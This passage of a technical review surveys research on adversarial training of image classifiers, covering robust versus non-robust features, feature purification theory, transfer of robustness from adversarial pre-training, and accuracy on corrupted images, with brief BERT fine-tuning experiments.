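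A robust feature can be spurious rather than core. The water behind a waterbird, for example, is spurious, but it can be highly robust because it fills much of the picture and no small perturbation can remove it. Discouraging non-robust features therefore does not by itself discourage reliance on the background, and in some settings adversarial training increases that reliance.

To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. For the first, they paired each CIFAR-10 image $x$ with a random training image, then changed the second image's pixels by gradient descent until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both. They gave the changed image the label of $x$. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on the original test set and considerable resistance to attacks. When they used an ordinary network's features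 instead, the new classifier was accurate on clean images but had almost no resistance.

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled throughout. When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained on the relabelled images still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. They also tried a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7%, even though the visible shape of a dog consistently predicted the wrong answer. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet animals into nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with a fixed rule. The perturbations must therefore have contained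 patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images.

These experiments measured clean and adversarial accuracy on the original task, not transfer to another task or performance under distribution shift. They also don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

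### Recovering an image from its features

If adversarially trained networks rely on patterns that people can see, images with similar features should look alike. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this with ResNet-50 networks. They started from one image, $x_1$, and changed its pixels to bring its features as close as possible to those of another image, $x_2$:

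$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2,$$

where $R$ is the feature extractor. With an ordinary network, the features came to match almost exactly while the picture still looked like $x_1$. With an adversarially trained network, the picture came to resemble $x_2$. Getting close to the target features also required a change far larger than the perturbation budget used in training, so the effect extends well beyond the small ball that the training objective covers. Engstrom and colleagues call these features approximately invertible. Maximising a single feature likewise produced recognisable content, such as stripes, which they could add to other photographs.

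The inversion also worked for images of classes absent from training and for structured random patterns. This is the most direct evidence here that the features might be useful on unfamiliar data, but it consists of reconstructed images rather than measurements of OOD accuracy. The reconstructions show that the features retain a good deal of information about an unfamiliar image, but not whether a head trained on photographs would use that information correctly on a sketch. Features from which one can redraw an image also presumably retain its background and style, which a classifier has to ignore under a correlation or domain shift.

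In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the features were useful for other kinds of training. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the same method and pre-trained networks on each in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in masked parts of images, and by removing noise from images. They measured linear-probe accuracy as a fraction of what the same training method achieved on the original images. In the worst of the four cases, this was 79% for the robust version and 31% for the non-robust version. The original experiments, which used only labels, had shown almost no difference, at 85% and 82%. Robust features are thus more reusable across training methods, at least for clean accuracy on one dataset.

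The same paper weakens the claim that robust images are enough to make a network robust. Li and colleagues tested networks with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. In one test, a classifier trained with labels on robust images reached 12.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.2% when they used contrastive pre-training on robust images. Some of the vulnerability must therefore come from how a network learns, as well as from the patterns in the data.

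### Feature purification

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose, which may make the two kinds hard to separate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, reached a related conclusion by analysing the weights of a two-layer ReLU network. In their account, adversarial training mostly cleans up a small part of each feature that ordinary training has already found, rather than discovering new robust features or discarding non-robust ones.

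Their inputs follow a sparse coding model,

$$x=Mz+\xi,$$

where the $d$ columns of $M$ are the underlying features, $z$ gives the strength of each, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ features are present in any one input, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, with weights $w^\star_j$. After ordinary training, the weights of hidden unit $i$ have the form

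$$w_i=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\alpha_{ij}w^\star_jM_j+\sum_{j\notin\mathcal N_i}\beta_{ij}w^\star_jM_j.$$

The set $\mathcal N_i$ contains only a few features with large coefficients, and for many units it contains just one. The second sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, gives the remaining features tiny coefficients. The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent adds a direction that correlates with the label on average over the data, and every feature correlates with the label a little. It has little effect on a clean input, where most of its features are absent, but an attacker can push all of them at once.

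Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the ordinary network becomes nearly perfect on clean data, but a small $\ell_2$ perturbation makes it misclassify nearly every input, even with more training examples. The damaging perturbation depends on the label but not on the particular network, which explains why it also works on networks trained independently. Adversarial training that starts from the ordinary network removes the mixtures and makes the network nearly perfect even under the worst perturbation of the same size. The theorem concerns adversarial accuracy on the training task. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the weights of deeper networks changed direction only modestly during adversarial training. A ResNet-34's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to over 42%.

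A single unit shows the arithmetic. Let it have weight 1 on one input coordinate and 0.1 on each of 100 others, with every coordinate standing for one feature. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the unit's input by $u^\top\delta$, where $u$ is the vector of weights. The largest possible change is $\varepsilon\|u\|_2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget and $\varepsilon\|u\|_1$ under an $\ell_\infty$ budget:

$$\|u\|_2=\sqrt{1+100\times0.1^2}=\sqrt2,\qquad \|u\|_1=1+100\times0.1=11.$$

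So an attacker can move this unit by $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ or $11\varepsilon$, but can move a pure unit, with weight 1 on one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, by at most $\varepsilon$ in either case. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ under $\ell_\infty$, the attacker can shift the mixed unit by 1.1, enough to cancel a main feature of strength 1. On a clean input with four of the 100 other features present, each with strength 1 and a random sign, those four typically shift the unit by only 0.2.

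The example also suggests why purification may help more with some corruptions than others. Independent random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each coordinate produces noise of standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ in the mixed unit and $\sigma$ in the pure one. The pure unit's advantage is far smaller than under the $\ell_\infty$ attack because random changes mostly cancel. If a corruption instead raised every coordinate by the same amount $s$, the mixed unit would move by the full $11s$.

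### Inheriting robustness from pre-training

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, extended this account to new tasks. They used a similar sparse coding model and a two-layer network whose units output zero unless their input passes a threshold. They compared the networks that achieve the lowest clean and adversarial losses, rather than following gradient descent. Many networks come close to the lowest clean loss, including some whose units respond to a mix of many features, but in any network that comes close to the lowest adversarial loss, all but a vanishing share of the units each respond to a single feature.

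Because of the threshold, pure units make the whole network more robust. Suppose an input contains 10 of 1,000 features, and each feature affects the output with weight 1. If every unit is pure, the units for absent features stay inactive, and an $\ell_2$ attack can change the output by about $\sqrt{10}\,\varepsilon\approx3.2\varepsilon$. If mixing causes every unit to respond, the change can reach $\sqrt{1000}\,\varepsilon\approx32\varepsilon$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the result depends on how features map to pixels. When each pixel is a feature, pure units are still best. For a broader class of mappings, Xing and colleagues could show only that units that mix a few features are better than units that mix many.

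They found a similar effect in contrastive learning, but only for pairs of different inputs. If two views show the same input, a feature absent from one is also absent from the other. Changing it in one view has little effect, because the network's similarity score multiplies the change by zero. With two different inputs, a feature absent from one may be present in the other, so changing it can affect the score. In a simulation, increasing the number of features per unit from one to ten raised the adversarial loss on different inputs from 0.83 to 0.99 but did not change the loss on matching views.

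For the new task, Xing and colleagues freeze the hidden layer and train a new output layer on clean data, as in a linear probe. If every hidden unit is pure, an attack raises the new task's loss by an amount of order $\varepsilon\sqrt k$, apart from a vanishing term. They also prove that the increase is much larger for some networks that minimize the clean pre-training loss. This explains how robustness can carry over from pre-training even when the downstream training uses only clean data. However, the theorem assumes that every unit is pure, whereas the pre-training result guarantees this only for nearly all units. It also requires the new task to have the same feature matrix $M$. The labels and the frequencies of the features may change, but a move from photographs to sketches would probably change how the features appear.

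Their experiments used ResNet-18 networks, with CIFAR-10 as the new task and PGD attacks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In every row below, the new head was trained only on clean images.

| Pre-training data | Pre-training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with labels | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, contrastive | 83.1% | 39.3% |
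| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, with labels | 64.9% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, contrastive | 74.9% | 18.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 84.0% | 0.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial, with labels | 32.3% | 13.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial, contrastive | 77.4% | 15.0% |

The strong results come from pre-training on CIFAR-10 itself, so the task stays the same and only the head is new. The new classifier inherits much less robustness when the datasets differ. The 10.8% accuracy under attack is hardly evidence of useful robustness, since a classifier that always answered "cat" would score 10%. Clean accuracy also fell in every comparison. However, robustness did have to come from the feature extractor. Adversarially training only the head on ordinary CIFAR-10 features gave 10.9% accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy to 47.7%.

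Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue on theoretical grounds in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* that adversarial training improves clean transfer. As Xing and colleagues summarise it, adversarial training helps to select better features from individual tasks, but the analysis does not cover nonlinear networks. In a linear network every unit always responds, so an attack has the same effect on the output however the features are divided among the units. The benefit in this analysis therefore cannot come from the kind of purification described above. The two theories are compatible, but proving one does not support the other, and neither establishes OOD accuracy.

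### Robust in-context learning

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) studies a linear transformer that learns in context, meaning that it learns each new task from $N$ clean examples in its input without changing its weights. The attacker may perturb only the query that follows the examples.

Each task has two classes, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means. All tasks share a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, but each applies its own random rotation $U$, which the transformer has to infer from the examples. The best classifier under attack takes the sign of

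$$\big[(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\big]^\top U^\top x,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the perturbation budget.

Suppose two features have means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. They are equally informative on clean data because the second feature's low variance makes up for its small mean. With $\tau=0$, the classifier gives them weights 1 and 10. With an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.51, $\tau$ is 1 and the weights become 0.50 and 0.10. This lowers clean accuracy from 92% to 85% but raises accuracy under attack from about 1% to 69%. Ilyas and colleagues had found the same pattern in a Gaussian model of a single task, where adversarial training made the classifier less sensitive to useful directions with low variance.

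The 2026 paper proves that a sufficiently deep linear transformer can learn the robust rule through adversarial pre-training. With $T$ pre-training tasks, its error under attack on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N.$$

The proof assumes at least $r$ layers, where $r$ is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which the mean is not zero. That many layers are not always necessary, since a two-layer model came close to the lowest possible error in a simulation with $r=10$. If $r\ge2$, standard pre-training falls short of the best adversarial accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples. If $r=1$, as when all variances are equal, the robust and ordinary classifiers point in the same direction and standard pre-training does just as well.

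Under the same condition, $r\ge2$, adversarial pre-training keeps the model below the best possible clean accuracy, however much data it receives. Robust prediction can also require more examples. In a high-dimensional version of the problem, one example is enough to come within a fixed margin of the best clean error, but coming within the same margin of the best adversarial error takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples.

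In simulations with 100 dimensions and 1,000 examples per task, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under attack from 45.1% to 77.6% compared with standard pre-training, but lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0%. The paper also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on pairs of image classes absent from pre-training. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4% with adversarial pre-training, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. The attacks changed compressed image features instead of pixels, and each query came from the same dataset as its examples. These experiments measured adversarial accuracy on new classes but did not test OOD accuracy.

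## Do adversarially pre-trained networks transfer better and withstand corruption?

Adversarially pre-trained networks often do better on new tasks than normally pre-trained networks, especially when the new task has few images or when researchers train only a new head. They also keep some resistance to adversarial attacks. The evidence that they handle corrupted images better is weaker. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself clearly raises accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but adversarial pre-training on ImageNet followed by ordinary fine-tuning raised it by only about one percentage point.

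### Passing on resistance to attack

An adversarially trained network can classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly and still fail on more than half of the attacked test images. More CIFAR-like training data might close this gap. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) instead trained a network adversarially on ImageNet, shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels, and then continued adversarial training on CIFAR for five epochs. Under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, up from 45.8% and 24.3% with adversarial training from scratch. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

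When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell by only about one point, so the gain did not depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of object. Ordinary pre-training gave no substantial resistance to attack, and neither did pre-training with targeted attacks, which push an image towards one particular wrong class. After adversarial pre-training, fine-tuning only the last layer on attacked CIFAR images gave 46.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than adversarially training a whole network from scratch.

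Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 5/255, then fitted a linear probe to CIFAR-10 using only clean images. The probe classified 22.7% of attacked images correctly, while a probe on an ordinary ImageNet network classified almost none. This is close to the adversarially trained network's 27% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, but far below the 53.1% from adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10.

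How much robustness transfers also depends on how similar the two tasks are. Shafahi and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 classes in half and adversarially trained a network on one half. Under attacks that changed pixels by up to 8/255, a new head for the same 50 classes reached 25.2% accuracy, while a head for the other 50 reached 15.9%.

Retraining too much of an adversarially trained network on clean images destroys its resistance to attack. Shafahi and colleagues could retrain the last few blocks of such a network on CIFAR without losing accuracy under attack, but that accuracy dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. To fine-tune the whole network, they needed an extra method to preserve its original features. With very few images per class, keeping the feature extractor frozen worked better than adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and attacked images. With more images, adversarial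 fine-tuning gave more resistance but took about three times as much computation.

### Accuracy on ordinary images from new tasks

Salman and colleagues tested whether the features also help when nobody attacks the network. They pre-trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5. Larger budgets lowered ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 75.8% with ordinary training, 74.1% with a budget of 0.25 and 62.8% with a budget of 3. They then transferred the networks to 12 datasets. For each dataset, they chose the best architecture and, for the adversarially trained networks, the best budget.

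| Dataset | Linear probe, standard | Linear probe, adversarial | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Birdsnap | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Caltech-101 | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
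| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

The average gain is 5.2 points for the linear probe and less than one point for full fine-tuning. More than half of the linear-probe gain comes from the two CIFAR datasets, and without them the average falls to 2.7 points. Adversarially trained networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects in photographs.

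All of these tasks measure transfer, not accuracy under distribution shift. The comparison also gave adversarial training more chances to score higher, since the search covered many budgets. Salman and colleagues chose the budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, which protects against lucky downstream training runs but not against luck in pre-training.

Higher ImageNet accuracy still helped transfer. Among six architectures that all had a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 96.0% for the network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy to 98.7% for the one with the highest. Salman and colleagues therefore propose that adversarial training makes features more useful for transfer but also lowers ImageNet accuracy, which makes them less useful. This would explain why the best budget is often small.

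### Why CIFAR favours large budgets

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explained the difference. They enlarged each CIFAR image sevenfold in both directions to fit the 224 × 224 input of an ImageNet network, so each original pixel covers about 49 new ones. An $\ell_2$ distance of 0.4 between two CIFAR images then grows to roughly $0.4\times\sqrt{49}=2.8$. A network trained to ignore changes of length 3 therefore misses only very small differences between the original CIFAR images. But in a sharp photograph of an aircraft, the details that distinguish one aircraft model from another may amount to much less than 3.

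To test this, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged them again and repeated the linear probes. Accuracy then varied with the budget on every dataset much as it did on CIFAR. Salman and colleagues call this supporting evidence rather than proof, because resolution is only a rough measure of how fine the relevant details are.

Another possible reason for the large CIFAR gains is that the enlarged images are blurry and lack the fine textures that ordinary ImageNet networks use. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, found some support for this with Caltech-101. After partial fine-tuning on images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, an adversarially pre-trained network reached 83.7% accuracy and an ordinary one 79.1%. When the highest spatial frequencies were removed instead, the networks reached 85.3% and 80.7%. Both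 gaps are 4.6 points, much larger than the 0.8 points Salman and colleagues found with full fine-tuning on normal Caltech-101 images, although the two groups trained differently.

### Conflicting results on CIFAR

Shafahi and colleagues had found the opposite effect on clean accuracy a year earlier. Both groups fitted linear probes to ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks and tried adversarial training with similar $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

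| Experiment | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shafahi and colleagues, budget 5/255 | 90.5% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 68.9% |
| Salman and colleagues, budget 4/255 | 78.2% | 93.4% | 55.6% | 77.2% |

Utrera and colleagues attribute the conflict to the norm, because their best networks used an $\ell_2$ budget. But the norm cannot be the whole explanation, since the networks in the second row also used $\ell_\infty$. The reported accuracies differ most for the ordinary networks, by 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100. Against the stronger baselines of Shafahi and colleagues, the adversarially trained networks in the second row would lead by only 3 to 4 points instead of 15 to 22.

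Shafahi and colleagues also used a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, and Salman and colleagues let some normalisation statistics change while fitting the head, even though they froze the pre-trained weights. Neither group established which difference matters, so the large CIFAR gains from linear probes are poor evidence of how much adversarial pre-training usually helps. The gains after full fine-tuning, 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100, are smaller but start from much stronger baselines.

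### Tasks with few images

Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned 14,400 networks from one ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, varying the amount of downstream data. They used six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST) and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST). The figures below compare ordinary pre-training with adversarial pre-training at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. In both cases, Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned only the head and the last three blocks, on clean images.

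| Dataset | 800 images, standard | 800 images, adversarial | All images, standard | All images, adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.2% | 78.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.6% | 33.7% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| SVHN | 49.2% | 71.2% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.7% | 85.2% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| KMNIST | 63.0% | 79.7% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 91.8% | 96.1% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

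With 800 training images, adversarial pre-training adds between 2.5 and 22 points. The gains are largest on house numbers and Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. With the full training sets of 50,000 or more images, the gain is below one point on every dataset, and those figures come from single runs. On four of the six datasets, a network trained from scratch on all the images did slightly better than either pre-trained network.

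Utrera and colleagues also tested whether random noise during pre-training would improve transfer as much as adversarial perturbations. Gaussian noise under the same $\ell_2$ limit helped, but less. Computing the adversarial perturbations with one attack step worked nearly as well as using 20.

One of their tests did involve a shift. It used Stylized ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which keeps the shapes but changes the textures. Without fine-tuning, the adversarially trained network classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the ordinary one 11.4%, even though the ordinary network was 18 points better on normal photographs. Both figures are low, but the difference suggests that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture. But relying less on texture is not enough to explain better transfer. Salman and colleagues pre-trained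 networks on Stylized ImageNet itself to make them insensitive to texture, and those networks transferred worse than the adversarially trained ones on every dataset they compared.

### Adversarial training and corrupted images

The bounds of Yi and colleagues cover only very small shifts, so whether adversarial training helps against ordinary corruption has to be tested by experiment. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 without pre-training and tested them on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the strongest level. Average accuracy was 57.75% with standard training, 71.0% with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1/6 and 73.78% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The $\ell_\infty$ training lowered clean accuracy by little more than one point.

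The effect on individual corruptions varies widely around the average. With $\ell_\infty$ training, accuracy rose from 34.8% to 80.2% on Gaussian noise and from 42.9% to 86.0% on pixelated images. But it fell from 67.0% to 41.0% on fog and from 36.8% to 16.1% on reduced contrast, where random guessing would give 10%.

Yi and colleagues suggest that these losses occur because fog and low contrast compress the range of pixel values. Suppose a corruption shrinks all brightness differences to a tenth of their size. A difference of 20/255 that helped separate two classes becomes 2/255, which is within the budget of changes that the network learned to ignore. Smaller budgets worked better for those corruptions, which is consistent with this explanation.

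The budget may also explain why earlier researchers disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training could make networks considerably worse on ImageNet-C, again mainly on fog and contrast, whereas other work had reported improvements on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that such studies often took existing networks whose budgets someone else had chosen for resisting attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets and averaged accuracy over all five severities:

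- with standard training, accuracy on corrupted images was about 74.6%;
- with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, it was 82.7%;
- with the usual budget of 8/255, it was 73.8%.

The budget that gives the most resistance to attack can reduce accuracy on clean images so much that the benefit for corrupted images disappears. Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets using the same corruptions they reported results on, which could have favoured the method, but choosing them on separate validation corruptions led to the same results.

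It is surprising that such small budgets help, because the corruptions typically move an image about ten times as far as the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 that gave 83.4% accuracy. Kireev and colleagues suggest that pushing the decision boundary away from an image in the worst direction also increases its average distance in other directions. They contrast this with training on Gaussian noise, which, at a standard deviation of 0.05 on each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, nearly always moves the image by close to $0.05\times\sqrt{3072}\approx2.8$. Training only on noisy images thus teaches the network little about images closer to the original, and its loss was lower at that noise level than on clean images. Mixing clean and noisy images half and half largely fixed this and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. That result overstates the benefit of noise training, though, because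 the benchmark itself contains Gaussian noise.

AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image alterations and penalises inconsistent predictions, beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C with 88.6% accuracy. Adding adversarial perturbations to the network's hidden layers raised this to 89.6%, so the two approaches are partly complementary.

### Results on ImageNet-C

Evidence from larger images is less consistent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 47.7% with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and to 48.4% with $\ell_2$. Yi and colleagues reported a much bigger gain on the full ImageNet-C, from 14.97% with standard training to 36.3% with $\ell_2$ and 33.4% with $\ell_\infty$.

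The 14.97% accuracy looks too low. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave ResNet-50 a mean corruption error of 76.7, measured relative to AlexNet's error. Since AlexNet's error is at most 100%, ResNet-50's average error is at most 76.7% and its accuracy at least 23.3%. Its actual accuracy is higher, because AlexNet classifies some corrupted images correctly. The ResNet-34 of Yi and colleagues is somewhat smaller, but its accuracy on clean images, 74.0%, is within two points of that of the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained, so a gap of more than eight points on corrupted images would be hard to explain. The adversarially trained networks of Yi and colleagues may still be better than a typical ResNet-34, but the reported gain of 21 points is not a reliable measure of the difference.

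The best ImageNet results come from AdvProp, a modified form of adversarial training that Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). AdvProp changes how the network handles batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different means and variances, so statistics computed from both together suit neither.

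1. Take a batch of clean images and create attacked versions, using a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers.
2. Pass the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the attacked ones through the auxiliary layers. All other weights are shared.
3. Update the network on both sets of images.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that only the main normalisation layers remain at test time. Clean images therefore benefit from weights that adversarial training has shaped, without the mismatch in statistics.

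Xie and colleagues reported that EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, gained 0.7 points in clean accuracy on ImageNet, 6.5 points on ImageNet-C and 4.8 on Stylized ImageNet. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the method with ResNet-50 and found gains of 0.8 points on ImageNet, 6.5 on ImageNet-C and 6.0 on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions. The ImageNet-R gain is evidence of improvement under a domain shift.

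On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that AdvProp was barely more accurate than plain adversarial training with a small budget (82.9% against 82.7%). Its advantage was larger on clean images (94.7% against 93.3%), so separate normalisation may do more to protect clean accuracy than to improve accuracy on corrupted images. Neither AdvProp experiment involved a new downstream task, so the results apply only to the adversarially trained network and don't show which benefits survive fine-tuning.

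### Separating pre-training from fine-tuning

Yi and colleagues tested adversarial pre-training most directly. They pre-trained ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet with or without an adversarial attack, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Pre-training on ImageNet | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
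| None | 68.59% | 71.89% |
| Standard | 69.69% | 71.87% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 70.63% | 73.69% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 70.68% | 73.89% |

With standard fine-tuning, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy by about one point over standard pre-training. Combining standard pre-training with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial fine-tuning raised it by more than four points, to 73.86%. Using adversarial training in both stages gave about 75%. Adversarial training therefore helped far more during fine-tuning than during pre-training, although the two gains were partly additive.

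A one-point difference could also be chance, since Yi and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. The gain was uneven across corruptions. With $\ell_2$ pre-training and standard fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 50.6% on shot noise, but fell from 82.0% to 78.0% on pixelated images and from 80.0% to 77.3% on frost.

Enlarging the images made a much bigger difference than either form of pre-training. A network trained from scratch in the standard way scored 57.75% on corrupted images at their original size and 68.59% on enlarged ones. Most of that improvement came from blurred and pixelated images, while accuracy on impulse noise fell.

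The experiment may understate what adversarial pre-training can do, because the fine-tuning was unusually aggressive. It apparently used the same settings as training from scratch, with 200 epochs and a high initial learning rate of 0.1, which could overwrite much of what the network had learned on ImageNet. The accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images also suggests this, since the network reached 94.65% after standard pre-training and fine-tuning, slightly less than the 95.21% without pre-training. Salman and colleagues used learning rates of 0.01 or lower and reached 96.1% with the smaller ResNet-18. Gentler fine-tuning, or a linear probe, might therefore preserve more of the benefit on corrupted images.

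### Experiments with text

Yi and colleagues also worked with BERT, a language model pre-trained to fill in hidden words. Words cannot change by a small amount, so they attacked the vectors that represent the words inside the network. They did this only during fine-tuning, so these experiments do not test adversarial pre-training.

Each model was trained on one source of text and tested on another. A model trained on short expert film reviews classified longer reviews by ordinary viewers with 90.1% accuracy after standard fine-tuning and 91.5% after adversarial fine-tuning with $\ell_2$. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, models trained on telephone conversations were 82.5% accurate on letters after standard fine-tuning and 84.1% accurate after adversarial fine-tuning with $\ell_\infty$. Results were mixed for judging how similar two sentences are. Adversarial fine-tuning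 raised the correlation with human ratings from 62.1 to 67.7, on a scale to 100, for models trained on headlines and tested on other news sentences, but slightly lowered it for models trained on video captions and tested on image captions.

Yi and colleagues connected these results to pre-training by comparing BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on more text and for more steps. Small perturbations changed RoBERTa's internal features less than BERT's, and RoBERTa was already known to do better on unfamiliar text. Yi and colleagues suggest that this stability explains its better accuracy. But RoBERTa also saw a wider range of text in pre-training, which could improve its accuracy on unfamiliar sources whether or not its features were more stable.

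## When does adversarial training make features rely on the wrong cues?

Adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features when those features make its predictions harder to attack. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed this in a linear model and found evidence of it in ImageNet networks, mainly those trained with $\ell_2$ perturbations. The extra reliance does harm only when the spurious correlation breaks, so tests on corrupted images can miss it because corruption can leave the correlation intact.

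### How the attack enters the loss

Moayeri and colleagues analyse linear regression with a Gaussian input $X$ that has covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The target is $Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$, where $W$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero on every spurious feature. An attacker may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ to the input, and training minimises the expected squared error under the worst such $\delta$.

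For a model with weights $\theta$, let $e=Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle$ be the error on a clean input. The attack changes this error by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$ in size. By Hölder's inequality, the largest possible change is $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The attacker chooses the sign that makes the error larger, so the worst squared error is

$$\big(|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

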